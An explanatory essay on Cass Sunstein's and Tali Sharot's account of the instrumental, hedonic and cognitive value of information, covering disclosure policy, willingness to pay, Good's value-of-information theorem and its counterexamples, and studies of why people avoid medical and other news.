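# Sunstein on the Hedonic and Instrumental Value of Information

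## What Sunstein's framework says

Cass Sunstein is an American legal scholar at Harvard who writes about regulation and behavioral economics, the study of how people's choices depart from the ideal ones in economic theory. He ran the White House Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs from 2009 to 2012, according to Porchlight Books, and much of his work there concerned disclosure rules, which require companies to give the public information about what they sell. In *Too Much Information*, Sunstein (2020) argues that governments should judge such information by what it contributes to human well-being. Information can help people make better decisions and can also make them happier or more miserable, and Sunstein wants regulators to count the effect on happiness even when it changes no decision.

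Sunstein came to this view as an enthusiast for disclosure. He had spent a lot of time on a rule requiring restaurants, including movie theaters, to post the calories in their food. When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finalized it, he emailed a friend the news. *Would You Want to Know?*, which he wrote with his main co-author on this subject, the University College London neuroscientist Tali Sharot, gives her whole reply as "CASS RUINED POPCORN." He found the reply deflating but thought she had a point. People go to the movies to have fun, and a calorie count makes them think about their weight just as the film is about to start. Sunstein still supports the mandate in his own summary of *Too Much Information*, but he tells the story because the rule had a drawback he hadn't been thinking about.

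The FDA had counted part of this loss. The nutrition scholar Marion Nestle (2014) searched the agency's documents for the lost pleasure mentioned in news stories and found it under "consumer surplus", the benefit buyers get from a product beyond what they pay for it. The agency expected some people to eat less because of the labels, and it counted a loss when they gave up food they liked. A lawyer at the advocacy group Public Citizen worried that companies could use the calculation to attack the rule in court. The calculation covers people who change what they eat, but Sunstein's friend might buy the same bucket of popcorn as before and enjoy it less. In *'They Ruined Popcorn'*, Sunstein (2018) makes the general point that many people lose something when they see a label, whether or not they choose differently.

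### Use, feeling and understanding

The instrumental value of information is its worth in helping a person make decisions. Car safety ratings have positive instrumental value for someone about to buy a car, but a forecast of next week's weather in Paris has none for someone who will not be there. Instrumental value can also be negative, because people misread information. The US government requires labels on genetically modified food although it sees no health risk in the food, and many shoppers mistake the label for a health warning. If a shopper then pays more for an alternative they would otherwise have liked less, an accurate label has led them to a worse decision.

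Hedonic value is how much better or worse a person feels knowing something than not knowing it. For example, an exam mark has positive hedonic value for a student who did well, negative value for one who failed, and roughly none for one who stopped caring about the course long ago. Because not knowing can itself feel good or bad, even a disappointing result can have positive hedonic value for someone who was miserable while waiting for it.

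In a 2020 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Sharot and Sunstein added cognitive value, which is what information is worth because it improves a person's understanding of themselves or the world, apart from its usefulness or how it makes them feel. In an interview with Harvard Law Today, Sunstein gave the examples of the history of South Africa, Shakespeare's life, and whether dogs come from wolves. Few people can use the fact about dogs, and it is unlikely to affect their mood much, but many would like to know it. In *Individual differences in information-seeking*, Kelly and Sharot (2021) propose that information has more cognitive value when a person already thinks about the subject often, because a fact about a familiar concept connects with more of what they have in mind.

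Sharot and Sunstein propose that people estimate all three values, each of which may be positive, zero or negative, and combine them with personal weights. In symbols, where I, H and C are the instrumental, hedonic and cognitive values a person expects:

V = aI + bH + cC

A person seeks the information if V is positive and avoids it if V is negative. The weights a, b and c differ between people, so two people who expect the same effects from the information can choose differently. Suppose two diners both think a calorie count would be fairly useful (I = 2), rather unpleasant (H = −3) and of no interest otherwise (C = 0). A diner who puts a weight of 1 on use and 0.5 on feeling gets V = 0.5 and reads the number. A diner with those weights reversed gets V = −2 and avoids it.

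The formula is a hypothesis about how people choose, and researchers have tested it. It does not establish whether people choose well. Its values are forecasts that people make before they know what the information is, but Sunstein's policy question is about how the information actually affects them afterwards. Much of the difficulty in his position comes from the difference between the forecasts and the actual effects.

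### His father's diagnosis

In 1976 Sunstein's father, a strong, athletic man of sixty, began to stumble on the tennis court. After a few weeks his wife insisted on taking him to the hospital for tests. She spoke to the doctors, came back into the room with a bright smile, and told him he had a reprieve and was just having normal headaches. The couple and their son had a celebratory meal in the hospital. An hour later, in the car, she told her son that his father had a fatal brain tumor and probably eighteen months to live. She said nothing could be done and they were not going to tell his father.

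Sharot and Sunstein reconstruct what she "probably" worked out, consciously or not. The hedonic value of the news to her husband was clearly negative. Its instrumental value was close to zero, since the disease was fatal whatever he did. She may also have concluded that the news would do little to improve his understanding of himself and his world. In their account, the hedonic harm outweighed the other two values, so she did not tell him.

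The second step is the most doubtful. Knowledge could not help him treat the tumor, but a man with eighteen months left has other decisions to make about money, work, whom to see and what to say to them. If those decisions count, the instrumental value of the diagnosis was well above zero, and how far above depended on what he would have wanted to do with the time. His wife may have known that better than anyone. The framework is compatible with her answer or the opposite one, because it provides categories for the argument rather than a conclusion.

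Her position was also unusual, Sharot and Sunstein point out, because she already knew the news. Someone deciding whether to look has to imagine the possible results, guess how likely each one is, and weigh the possible benefit against the harm. Sharot faced such a choice when she was pregnant with her second child and her doctor offered prenatal whole-exome sequencing, a test for genetic abnormalities linked to a wide range of diseases. She said yes at once. Her doctor asked whether she wanted to consider first what she would do with the result, since it might show genes associated with a condition but not the likelihood or the prognosis. She had no idea what she would do with it, but she wanted it anyway. Her answer fitted the classic economic view that free information can only help. The test found nothing. A different result, she and Sunstein write, might have brought despair and confusion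 without any clear course of action, and a parent who declines the test may be giving that possibility more weight than she did.

### Better lives or a right to know

*Too Much Information* is mainly about when government should require companies, employers, hospitals and others to disclose what they know. Sunstein's answer, quoted in Law & Liberty's review, *A Little Knowledge Is a Dangerous Thing*, is "When information would significantly improve people's lives." He contrasts this with a general right to know, which he thinks leads governments to require disclosures that are useless or harmful. The two standards can give different results for labels on genetically modified food. A right to know would seem to cover these labels, since they are true and concern what people eat, but Sunstein's standard counts against them if they mostly cause needless alarm and higher grocery bills.

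US agencies have sometimes taken the opposite view, that informing people does some good whatever happens next. When the Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Transportation redesigned the fuel-economy labels on cars in 2011, they admitted that they had no data to quantify the benefits. They expected drivers to gain, but they also wrote that "informed choice is an end in itself". Nearly any true and relevant label would meet that standard, so an agency cannot use it to tell a good label from a pointless one or to decide when a page has enough warnings.

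The agencies' side has a stronger argument when a disclosure is meant to help someone other than its reader. US securities regulators required companies to report their use of "conflict minerals" in the hope of reducing violence in the Congo. Sunstein's standard can include any lives saved there, but the report's instrumental and hedonic value to an American shopper does not measure that benefit.

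A more personal objection concerns autonomy, a person's authority over their own life. Law & Liberty's reviewer discusses the book alongside *The Farewell*, a 2019 film about a case much like that of Sunstein's father. A Chinese family learns that the grandmother has lung cancer and a few months to live, and decides not to tell her, in order to bear the burden for her. Her Americanized granddaughter thinks this is wrong because the life is her grandmother's and other people have taken it upon themselves to manage it. Her objection does not depend on believing that the truth would make her grandmother happier.

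In a 2021 lecture reported in *When is knowledge power?* (Rhodes, 2021), Sunstein said he wanted to honor people's wish not to be terrified or distressed, but "not by withholding information from people who desire it, not ever by lying". By that rule, his mother's story about headaches was wrong, though kind, and so is a family's cheerful lie to a grandmother. This concession leaves him with a narrower position that is easier to defend, that autonomy includes the freedom not to be told. A patient who asks should get an answer, and a patient who would rather not hear should be able to say so. But a moviegoer cannot decline to see a number printed on the menu board, so requiring everyone to see it because some people have a right to it overrides the choice of those who would rather not.

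This reply works best where people can say what they want. Sunstein's father never got the chance, because asking him would have revealed the news.

### Putting a price on not knowing

If feelings count, they have to be weighed against fuel savings and heart attacks, which are measured in different units. Sunstein's common measure is willingness to pay, the most money a person would give up to learn a fact or to avoid learning it. A single sum can reflect how useful the information is, how it makes the person feel and how interesting it is. Sunstein compares this with what agencies usually do. Some say that the benefits of a label cannot be quantified. Some calculate only how large the benefits would need to be to cover the costs. Others project an outcome such as better health, which overstates the gain because it leaves out people who enjoy their popcorn less after reading the label.

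Suppose a theater has a hundred customers. Forty would pay 50 cents each to see the calorie count, thirty would pay a dollar each not to see it, and thirty do not care. The label would bring 20 dollars of benefit and 30 dollars of loss, so it would do more harm than good even though more people want it than mind it. To make this calculation for real labels, researchers have to ask about both the benefits and the losses, as Reisch, Sunstein and Kaiser did in surveys across eleven nations for *What Do People Want to Know?* (2021).

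Sunstein has written about willingness to pay repeatedly in the last two years, and he defends it on grounds of welfare and autonomy. People usually know better than officials what a thing is worth to them, and the measure does not force anyone to buy what they think is not worth the price. In *Willingness To Pay* (2025), Sunstein calls it the best and most administrable method available, though not a perfect one. In *WTP* (2025), he adds two philosophical worries, that people may have come to want less because of their circumstances and that pricing certain goods turns them into commodities. In *Two Cheers for Willingness to Pay* (April 2026), he calls the practice "a precious human achievement" and gives it two cheers, "possibly two-and-a-half".

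In *Are Food Labels Good?*, Sunstein observes that people often lack the information they would need to say what more information is worth to them. This problem goes deeper than ordinary ignorance about a product, because people can't try out a diagnosis before paying for it, as they could a coat. If they knew exactly what it would reveal, they would no longer need to buy it. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Sunstein (2020) holds that regulators should presume in favor of people's choices about their own lives, provided those choices are adequately informed and sufficiently free of bias. Choices about whether to become informed will often not be adequately informed.

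People also make hedonic forecasting errors, which are wrong predictions of how good or bad something will make them feel, or for how long. Kahneman and Sugden (2005), in *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation*, give two reasons why these errors are systematic. People underestimate how far they will adapt to changed circumstances, and they exaggerate the importance of whatever they are attending to at the moment. For example, a woman who imagines learning that she carries a gene for a serious disease pictures the day of the result, not an ordinary day two years later when she is thinking about something else. She may then offer a lot of money to avoid distress that would have faded. If this mistake is common, willingness to pay overstates the harm that unwelcome information does.

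Other biases can also lead people to undervalue information. A calorie count or a bad review hurts immediately but helps later, so people who give too much weight to the present will pay too little for useful but unpleasant facts. Sunstein told Harvard Law Today that some law professors do not read their course evaluations. In *Miswanting* (2026), he adds that it is "not a lot of fun" to think one faces serious dangers, so some people become too optimistic about their situation. They would pay little for a warning, even though they might be the ones who most need it.

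Tastes can also change. A diner who hates calorie counts today may, after a year of reading them, come to prefer lighter food and be glad of the numbers. The price they named at the start reflected their old tastes. It is not obvious whether that valuation or a later one should count, and more information at the start would not settle the question.

Willingness to pay also depends on how much money people have. In an older exchange, Sunstein considered poor people who would be willing to pay 120 dollars for health insurance but could afford only 60. He argued that government does not help them by making them pay the higher sum and would do better to give them more resources. Heinzerling (2013) objected that willingness to pay had turned into ability to pay "without so much as a blink". The objection also applies to information, since a poor tenant's low bid for a report on lead in the pipes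 is weak evidence of how much the report would help the tenant's children. Sunstein now accepts that low bids from people without money pose a problem, and that analysts might need to give those bids extra weight.

Sunstein does not sound entirely settled on how much all this should count against the measure. In *Miswanting*, which appeared in July 2026, three months after the two cheers, he writes that if willingness to pay is only loosely connected with welfare, "we need to abandon WTP" and look directly at what would improve people's lives. For information, that means comparing how people fare after they learn something with how similar people fare who did not learn it. *Too Much Information* ends its discussion of the measure similarly, by calling for agencies to study the actual effects of disclosure, which might be strongly positive or strongly negative. Law & Liberty's reviewer, who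 mostly agrees with Sunstein, complained that this gives very little guidance to an official who has to write a rule this year.

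## Why classical theory says free information never hurts, and where feelings enter

Sharot's immediate yes to the genetic test agrees with a theorem that a person facing a decision can expect to do at least as well by looking at free information first as by deciding without it. The proof takes only a few lines, but it assumes that people care about what happens to them and not about what they know.

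The best-known version of the argument is a three-page note that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967 to answer a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Ayer imagined betting on a horse named Eclipse. A bettor could work out its chances knowing only that the champion jockey will ride it, or knowing that and many other facts, and each probability would be correct relative to its own evidence. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer the probability based on more evidence. Good answered that a person who uses more evidence can expect to choose better. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds the same idea in a 1961 book by Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer, in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, and in a two-page note by Frank Ramsey that the philosopher Brian Skyrms came across in the Cambridge archives in 1986.

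### The theorem and its proof

In one of Hosiasson's examples, a photographer is deciding whether to travel to a country town on Sunday to take pictures that require fine weather. Suppose he can see a free forecast on Saturday night. He can go if it is good and stay home if it is bad, or he can ignore it and do what he would have done anyway, so seeing it leaves him no worse off.

To put this generally, let a be an action, s a possible state of the world, and u(a, s) how good the outcome is. Someone who picks the best action without any news expects

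maxₐ Σₛ P(s) u(a, s)

Someone who first hears a piece of news e, and then picks the best action in light of it, expects

Σₑ P(e) maxₐ Σₛ P(s | e) u(a, s)

The theorem is that the second quantity is never smaller than the first. Suppose a* is the best action without news. It is still available after any particular piece of news, so the best action then is at least as good as a*. Averaged over everything the news might be, the revised probabilities P(s | e) equal the original P(s), so a* does as well on average as it did before, and choosing the best action each time does at least that well. The difference between the two quantities is the classical value of information. It is zero if a* remains best whatever the news is, and positive otherwise.

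### What a test is worth

Suppose a woman has a 0.2 probability of a medical condition that would reduce her welfare by 100 units. A precaution would reduce her welfare by 10 but cut the loss from the condition to 30. Her expected loss is 0.2 × 100 = 20 if she does nothing and 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 16 if she takes the precaution, so without more information she takes it.

With a free and perfect test, she takes the precaution only if the test finds the condition. Four times in five she is healthy and bears no cost. One time in five she has the condition, and she bears 10 for the precaution and 30 for the damage. Her expected cost falls from 16 to 0.2 × 40 = 8, so the test is worth 8. All of this value comes from the good result, which spares her a precaution she doesn't need, because after a bad result she takes the precaution she would have taken anyway.

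A poor test can be worth nothing even though it provides real evidence. If the test is right only 55 percent of the time, a negative result lowers her probability from 0.2 to about 0.17. The precaution is worth taking at any probability above one in seven, so she takes it after either result. A perfect test is also worth nothing if the precaution doesn't work, because then her expected cost is 20 whether or not she learns the result. Sunstein's mother seems to have thought her husband was in that position. Under the classical theory, she would have had no reason either to tell him or to keep quiet.

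### When it makes sense to pay not to know

A test counts as free only if taking it has no drawbacks that the woman minds. If her insurer raises her premium once she has taken it, it was not free. In a negotiation, other people may behave differently because they know what she knows, which can leave her worse off than if she had not looked. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls Good's conclusion "clearly false" and examines what the proof presupposes. One assumption is that she is certain to revise her probabilities correctly. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, argues that people have good reasons to doubt this about themselves, and that the doubt can make it rational to refuse free and relevant information. For example, a woman who suspects she would take a faint shadow on a scan to mean that she is dying can't count on choosing well afterwards.

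The assumption that matters most for Sunstein is that u(a, s) depends only on the action and the state of the world. Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld discuss it in *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2008) with the example of a mystery play. A theatergoer may reasonably pay not to learn who did it before the play starts, because watching without knowing the ending is a different outcome for her from watching while knowing it. The proof relies on a* still being available after the news, but once she learns the ending, she can no longer choose to watch the play in ignorance.

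Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues, in *The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information*, describe a similar case, in which a dieter who has already decided to eat a dessert refuses to read the nutritional facts so that he can enjoy it. They count the loss he would suffer from reading them as negative instrumental value, since the information would spoil something he is about to do. Sunstein would call the same loss hedonic, as he did with the popcorn. The choice of label matters little as long as nobody counts the loss twice.

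Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld also consider people who hold a set of probabilities because their evidence doesn't settle on a single number. These people may pay to avoid information even if they have no feelings about it. Suppose a ticket costs 4 and pays 10 if a fair coin has landed heads. It is worth 5 on average, so it is worth buying. A friend then offers to tell the buyer whether "Did the coin land heads?" and "Did a certain horse win yesterday?" have the same answer. She has no idea about the horse, so for her the probability that it won could be anything from 0 to 1. If the friend says "the same", the probability of heads becomes equal to the probability that the horse won. If the friend says "different", it becomes one minus that. In either case, the probability of heads could now be anything from 0 to 1, so a cautious buyer who judges a ticket by the worst probability in her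 set will refuse it. She can foresee this, so she should pay a little not to be told.

Philosophers call this widening of a probability "dilation". Grünwald and Halpern, in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, show that ignoring the information avoids it. But a buyer who ignores the information acts against their own rule for choosing. Bradley and Steele (2015), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, treat the case as a conflict between two attractive views: that paying to avoid free evidence is irrational, and that a rational person may have imprecise beliefs.

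### Adding dread to the example

Anticipatory feelings, meaning hope or dread felt now about something that may happen later, make knowledge part of the outcome just as the mystery play does. Let D(p) be how bad the woman in the medical example feels when she thinks the condition has probability p. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that a treatable condition frightens her as much as an untreatable one. The expected hedonic value of a perfect test is her dread now minus her average dread afterwards:

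H = D(0.2) − [0.2 × D(1) + 0.8 × D(0)]

If dread is proportional to probability, say D(p) = 30p, she starts with a dread of 6. A bad result has one chance in five and adds 24, and a good result has four chances in five and removes 6. Weighted by those chances, each effect is 4.8, so they cancel out. The same is true for any starting probability. If she expected the test to raise her probability on average, she should have raised it already, so the expected increases and decreases must balance before she looks.

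Feelings therefore affect the expected value of a test only when dread is not proportional to probability. Suppose D(p) = 30p², so that a small risk hardly bothers her. Her dread now is only 1.2. A good result removes that 1.2, but a bad result adds 28.8, so the hedonic value is −4.8. Suppose instead that D(p) = 30√p, so that even a small risk bothers her a lot. Her dread falls from 13.4 now to an average of 6 after the test, so the hedonic value is about +7.4.

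| Dread at probability p | Hedonic value of the test | Total value if the precaution works | Total value if it does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or 30p | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 30p² | −4.8 | 3.2 | −4.8 |
| 30√p | 7.4 | 15.4 | 7.4 |

With the squared curve, she should take the test if the precaution works and skip it if nothing can be done. If her dread were twice as strong, the test's hedonic value would be −9.6, and she would refuse it even though it is worth 8 to her in other ways.

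Chen (2026), in *Information Greenhouse*, models a patient like this and a doctor who wants only to maximize his chance of good health. The test is free and perfectly accurate. If the doctor warns the patient how badly the disease goes without treatment, he may be more willing to accept treatment but too frightened to take the test. Chen finds that if extreme pessimism would keep the patient from taking the test, the doctor does best by committing in advance to give him reassuring information about the untreated disease if the result is bad. She has to commit in advance because, once she has the result, she would rather frighten him into treatment.

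### Eliaz and Spiegler's objection

With squared dread, the hedonic value of a perfect test at probability p is −30p(1 − p), which is −4.8 at both 0.2 and 0.8. Under this formula, a woman who is probably healthy dislikes the test exactly as much as a woman who is probably ill. That seems wrong, because many people are happy to have good news confirmed and would rather not hear bad news.

Eliaz and Spiegler (2006), in *Can anticipatory feelings explain anomalous choices of information sources?*, show that the problem extends beyond the squared curve. Suppose a patient wants accurate tests when he is fairly sure he is healthy but avoids them when he is fairly sure he is ill. No model of this type can produce that behavior if he updates his beliefs correctly and maximizes his average feeling.

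Their argument starts from the fact that a test doesn't change the probability of illness, p, on average. Adding a feeling proportional to p therefore doesn't affect which tests a person wants, so the curve relating feelings to p can always be tilted until certain health and certain illness both feel like zero. A perfect test then always leads to a feeling of zero. Suppose a patient is almost sure he is ill and likes every vaguer test at least as much as the perfect one. One vaguer test will probably confirm that he is ill but has a small chance of leaving him with a 30 percent probability of illness. Since he likes that test at least as much as the perfect one, a belief of 30 percent must feel no worse than zero. The same reasoning works for any other probability. He would therefore never gain by moving to certainty, so he has no reason to want the perfect test even when he is probably healthy.

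Because of the tilting, the test can have the same hedonic value for someone who would be glad to have the condition. If that person's pleasure is 60p − 30p², which rises steadily from 0 to 30, the test's hedonic value is again −30p(1 − p). An observer who saw only which tests the two people took could not tell who feared the condition and who hoped for it.

One possible solution is a curve that bends one way for good prospects and the other way for bad ones. With such a curve, a person can prefer a perfect test to no test when optimistic and the reverse when pessimistic. But by Eliaz and Spiegler's proof, it still can't describe a patient who always prefers the vaguer test. Golman and colleagues note that the curve's shape is the opposite of the one in prospect theory, the standard psychological account of how people value gains and losses.

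Eliaz and Spiegler suggest dropping the assumption that people update correctly, which they think is the weak point, rather than concluding that feelings are irrelevant. Gershman's model in *Subjective functions* (2025) goes in this direction. Its agents look for results better than they predicted, and those whose estimates are too optimistic avoid information because it would disappoint them. A person who updated correctly could not expect to be disappointed on average, but plenty of people expect disappointment when they put off opening a bank statement.

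### How news draws attention

Golman and colleagues keep the assumption that people update their beliefs correctly. In their model, a belief affects how people feel in proportion to the attention they pay to it, and news draws attention to the belief it concerns. Someone who suspects she did badly at work can think about other things, but that is harder just after she reads her manager's evaluation.

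In a simplified version, suppose a patient's feeling is +10 when she is certain she is healthy and −20 when she is certain she is ill, and changes linearly with the probability of illness in between. Suppose also that any news makes the feeling 1.5 times as strong. If her probability of illness is 0.2, her average feeling is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, and the test raises it to 6. If the probability is 0.8, the average is −14, and the test lowers it to −21. She therefore wants the test when she is probably healthy and avoids it when she is probably ill, a pattern the older models could not produce.

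The full model is more complicated because attention grows with surprise. A bad result would surprise an optimist, so she may still fear the test. Golman and colleagues derive the prediction that people want information more when every possible answer becomes more pleasant. But for Eliaz and Spiegler's patient, the two possible answers stay the same and only their odds change, so the model does not fully answer their objection.

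Golman and colleagues treat the desire for information as the sum of instrumental value, curiosity and motivated attention. Curiosity is the gain from becoming less uncertain about a question, with attention to the question held fixed. It is never negative in their model, and it is larger for questions already on a person's mind. Motivated attention is the change in feeling from thinking more about the answer, and it is positive for pleasant answers and negative for painful ones. They match motivated attention to hedonic value and curiosity to cognitive value in Sharot and Sunstein's framework.

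The match is imperfect. Curiosity in this model is relief from uncertainty, which the person feels, so Sunstein's definition would count it as hedonic.

Researchers tested the theory in five online experiments with 2,361 people, none of whom could use the information. They measured how much unpaid effort people would make to get it. In two of the experiments, participants tried to win $2 by solving picture puzzles, and most of them failed the last one. They could then click for its solution without knowing how many clicks it would take. In the larger of the two, with 838 people, the researchers arranged the puzzles so that some participants usually needed only the last one to win the money. Those who failed it clicked 5.7 times on average, compared with 4.3 for people who had usually missed other puzzles as well. In the other, with 157 people, participants clicked 4.3 times when they were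 offered the solution immediately and 3.2 times when they were offered it a day later.

In the other three experiments, people took a test of recognizing emotions in photographs of faces. To learn their scores, they had to do three minutes of dull work for no pay. When the bonus for passing was a dollar, 42 percent did the work, compared with 31 percent when it was five cents, even though they would find out about the bonus either way. Delay had a weaker effect here. When the offer came within fifteen minutes, 46 percent started the work, compared with 37 percent when it came a day later, a gap that could be due to chance. The difference was clearer among people who responded within an hour. These results make it harder to use willingness to pay as a measure of what information is worth. If a day's delay changes how much people will do for an answer, the amount they say they would pay depends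 partly on when someone asks.

The last experiment, with 498 people, bears most directly on good and bad news. Participants took an easy or a hard version of the test, and the researchers then showed each of them two possible scores, one of which was theirs. When both scores were above average, 60 percent did the work to find out which was right. The figure was 54 percent when the news could go either way and 39 percent when both scores were below average. The theory predicts this pattern, although people who had just struggled through a hard test may also have been readier to stop. Still, 39 percent of those shown two disappointing scores worked for no reward to find out which was theirs. Curiosity can evidently outweigh a small blow to the ego, but a poor face-reading score is much less serious than a medical diagnosis.

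The model also implies that avoiding bad news can be a mistake by the avoider's own standards. Attention jumps when the news arrives but fades as the person gets used to it, and a settled question eventually takes up less attention than an open one. Golman and colleagues give the example of a parent with a nagging suspicion that a child is taking drugs. A parent who doesn't ask avoids the immediate distress of having the suspicion confirmed, but continues to suspect.

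The −4.8 in the medical example leaves out adaptation, because the calculation keeps dread after a bad result fixed at 30. Even when nothing can be done about the condition, the test has positive hedonic value if the woman adapts enough that this dread averages less than 6 over the period that matters to her, while the dread of not knowing would have stayed at 1.2.

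## What surveys, experiments and medical studies show

In *Get Ready for a Future With a Genetic Crystal Ball*, Sunstein describes an online survey in which he asked about 400 Americans what they would like to know. The year of their likely death drew the least interest, with 27 percent wanting to know it. Forty-seven percent wanted to know whether they would get Alzheimer's disease, and 58 percent wanted to know whether they had a genetic predisposition to particular cancers. About 57 percent wanted to know if their partner had ever cheated on them. But 58 percent did not want to know how much warmer the planet will be in 2100.

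Sunstein thinks many people ask themselves whether they could do anything about bad news. That fits the large gap between the shares of participants who wanted to know about cancer and about their year of death. But the gap between cancer and Alzheimer's is only 11 percentage points, and nearly half of the participants wanted to know about Alzheimer's, which he thinks people can do little about. Some of them may have wanted to plan and others may have hoped to hear that they were safe, but yes-or-no answers don't distinguish between these motives.

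Only 43 percent of respondents wanted calorie information for themselves, although overwhelming majorities in nationally representative surveys favor requiring restaurants to post it. People can support a label for other people's sake, so support for the rule is a poor measure of how many diners would be glad to see calorie counts.

Sunstein recruited his participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay, and he acknowledges that they were not nationally representative. He found it amazing that only 54 percent wanted to know how the stock market would be doing on January 1, 2020, and he suggests that the rest may not have realized how valuable this would be. But someone who does online tasks to pay the rent may have no money to invest, so this information may have little instrumental value for them.

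### Measuring the reasons

Kelly and Sharot tried to measure people's reasons for wanting information in five studies with 543 participants. In the first, people imagined that friends and family had rated them on 40 traits, such as honest or lazy. They marked, from −3 to +3, how much they wanted to see each rating. Then they judged how useful the rating would be, how they would feel if they saw it and if they never did, and how often they thought about the trait. Kelly and Sharot used the difference between the two feelings to measure hedonic value and the frequency of thought to measure cognitive value.

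Usefulness, feeling and frequency of thought each predicted the wish to know among the 80 people whose answers Kelly and Sharot could analyze, with coefficients of 0.114, 0.123 and 0.091. If a person found one rating a point more useful than another, and the two were otherwise alike, the wish to see it was about 0.11 points stronger on average. Going from the bottom of the usefulness scale to the top would add only about 0.7 points. Still, a model with all three predictors fit the answers better than models with one or two of them.

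Kelly and Sharot also estimated weights for each person, corresponding to a, b and c in the formula for the value of information. They called a motive dominant if its weight was at least 1.25 times each of the others. Later studies repeated this with financial questions, such as the unemployment rate in Europe, and with health questions, such as whether one has a gene that makes Alzheimer's more likely.

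| Subject | People analyzed | Usefulness dominant | Feeling dominant | Frequent thought dominant | No dominant motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own traits (first study) | 80 | 20% | 28% | 26% | 26% |
| Finance (first session) | 122 | 43% | 18% | 20% | 20% |
| Health | 116 | 58% | 20% | 11% | 11% |

Usefulness mattered far more for health and money than for personality. The weights people gave to feeling, frequent thought and usefulness were partly stable over time. When 124 people answered questions about new traits three weeks later, agreement between their two sets of weights, on a scale where 1 means perfect stability, was 0.54 for feeling, 0.56 for frequent thought and 0.30 for usefulness. For financial questions, the weight on frequent thought showed almost no stability (0.02), so that weight looks less like a lasting feature of a person.

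These studies show how people explain their wishes, but people may act differently. The friends' ratings were imaginary, so participants would never see them, whatever they answered. Participants stated their wishes before rating the reasons, and some may have adjusted the reasons to fit. How often someone thinks about a trait is a rough measure of cognitive value, because a person who often thinks about being unreliable may be curious or just worried. Kelly and Sharot acknowledge that their data are correlational and can't establish what causes people to seek information. Participants were also predicting how they would feel, and their predictions may be wrong.

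### Who avoids medical news

James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, had his genome sequenced but asked the researchers to withhold what they found about one gene, APOE, because of its link to Alzheimer's. Offer, Oglanova and colleagues (2025) open *Prevalence and predictors of medical information avoidance* with his case. They combined 92 studies and six further datasets, covering 564,497 people in 25 countries, and found that about 30 percent avoided medical information or thought they probably would.

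The avoidance rate was 24 percent for diabetes, 29 percent for cancer, 32 percent for HIV, 40 percent for Huntington's disease and 41 percent for Alzheimer's. Huntington's is an inherited, fatal brain disease that a genetic test can reveal decades before symptoms appear. The order roughly fits the idea that people avoid news they can't use, since doctors can manage diabetes but can't cure Huntington's or Alzheimer's.

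The evidence for that ranking is weaker than it looks from the percentages. The Alzheimer's figure comes from three studies with a total of 251 people, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 2 to 81 percent. The interval for Huntington's (26 to 55 percent) overlaps with the one for diabetes (13 to 36 percent). The studies also counted different things as avoidance, including refusing a test, putting off a doctor's visit and failing to return for a result. Someone who never returns for an HIV result may dread it, or may have been unable to get time off work.

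Even if the percentages are right, whether a disease is treatable leaves much unexplained about who avoids information about it. A quarter of people avoid information about diabetes, which could help them, and about 60 percent don't avoid information about Huntington's even though it can't lead to a cure.

Other predictors help with the first group. Avoidance was more common among people who felt overwhelmed by information (a correlation of 0.26) or expected stigma (0.36, from only three studies). It was less common among people who trusted the medical system (−0.25) or felt able to manage their health (−0.28). Trust and confidence affect how useful the news is for deciding what to do. Even if a disease is treatable, the diagnosis is of little practical use to a patient who thinks the doctors are incompetent or doubts that he could stick to the treatment. Stigma adds a drawback to testing,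 because other people may treat the patient differently. Feeling overwhelmed is harder to place in Sunstein's framework. Reading a long leaflet takes effort whatever the news is, and none of his three values includes that effort unless it also feels bad.

These correlations are all modest, and causation may run in both directions, since people who avoid doctors have little chance to learn to trust them. Surprisingly, feeling threatened by a disease had no average relationship with avoidance, though individual studies found correlations from −0.42 to 0.28. A greater threat gives people more reason to find out but also more to dread, so the two effects may cancel out.

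Offer and colleagues had also planned to analyze how avoidance affects well-being and life expectancy, but they found too little data. Researchers have much more often counted the people who avoid information than checked how they fare, which is what Sunstein's policy question is about.

### Giving people something to do

Balietti, Budjan and colleagues (2023), in *Strategic Ignorance and Perceived Control*, tested whether being able to act on bad news makes people more willing to hear it. In their online experiment with 2,031 people in India, everyone read about the health effects of air pollution, and a randomly chosen group also read about ways to protect themselves, such as masks, air purifiers and better ventilation. Participants then chose whether to learn how many years of life expectancy people in their home district lose to pollution there. The average loss was about six years.

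The researchers honored each choice with a probability of only 60 percent, so some people saw the number against their wishes. Everyone then counted coins in pictures for two minutes. Those who had seen the number could earn up to 40 rupees, about 50 US cents, for remembering it.

The advice made no difference to avoidance. Of those who received it, 8.2 percent did not want the number, compared with 7.9 percent of the others. But it improved memory. The share who could not recall the number to within half a year was 19.8 percent with the advice and 26.5 percent without it.

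Both results differed for the most optimistic participants, who had rated their local air as very good. Among them, the advice raised the share who wanted the number by 6 percentage points and the share who remembered it by 14. Their optimism had little basis, since pollution shortened lives in their districts by about as much as in the districts of people who had rated their air as middling. In a repeat with 2,264 Americans, who lose only about half a year of life to pollution on average, the advice had no overall effect on either outcome, though it again helped optimists remember the number.

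The journal version, *Strategic Ignorance and the Perceived Efficacy of Taking Action* (Balietti, Budjan and colleagues, 2026), emphasizes memory. The University of Zurich's public summary, *The Comfort of Not Knowing*, goes further and suggests that people are more willing to face difficult information when they think they can make a difference. That holds for the optimists, but not for the Indian sample as a whole. One reason may be that 92 percent of people were willing to see the number without any advice, so the share could not rise much.

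The memory result also has more than one possible explanation. People may push an unpleasant number out of their minds, or those who had just read about masks may have found the number more relevant and paid more attention to it. Balietti and colleagues don't claim to know which happened. There is some sign of motivated forgetting, because in the group without advice, people who had asked not to see the number were about 20 points less likely to remember it than those who had wanted it.

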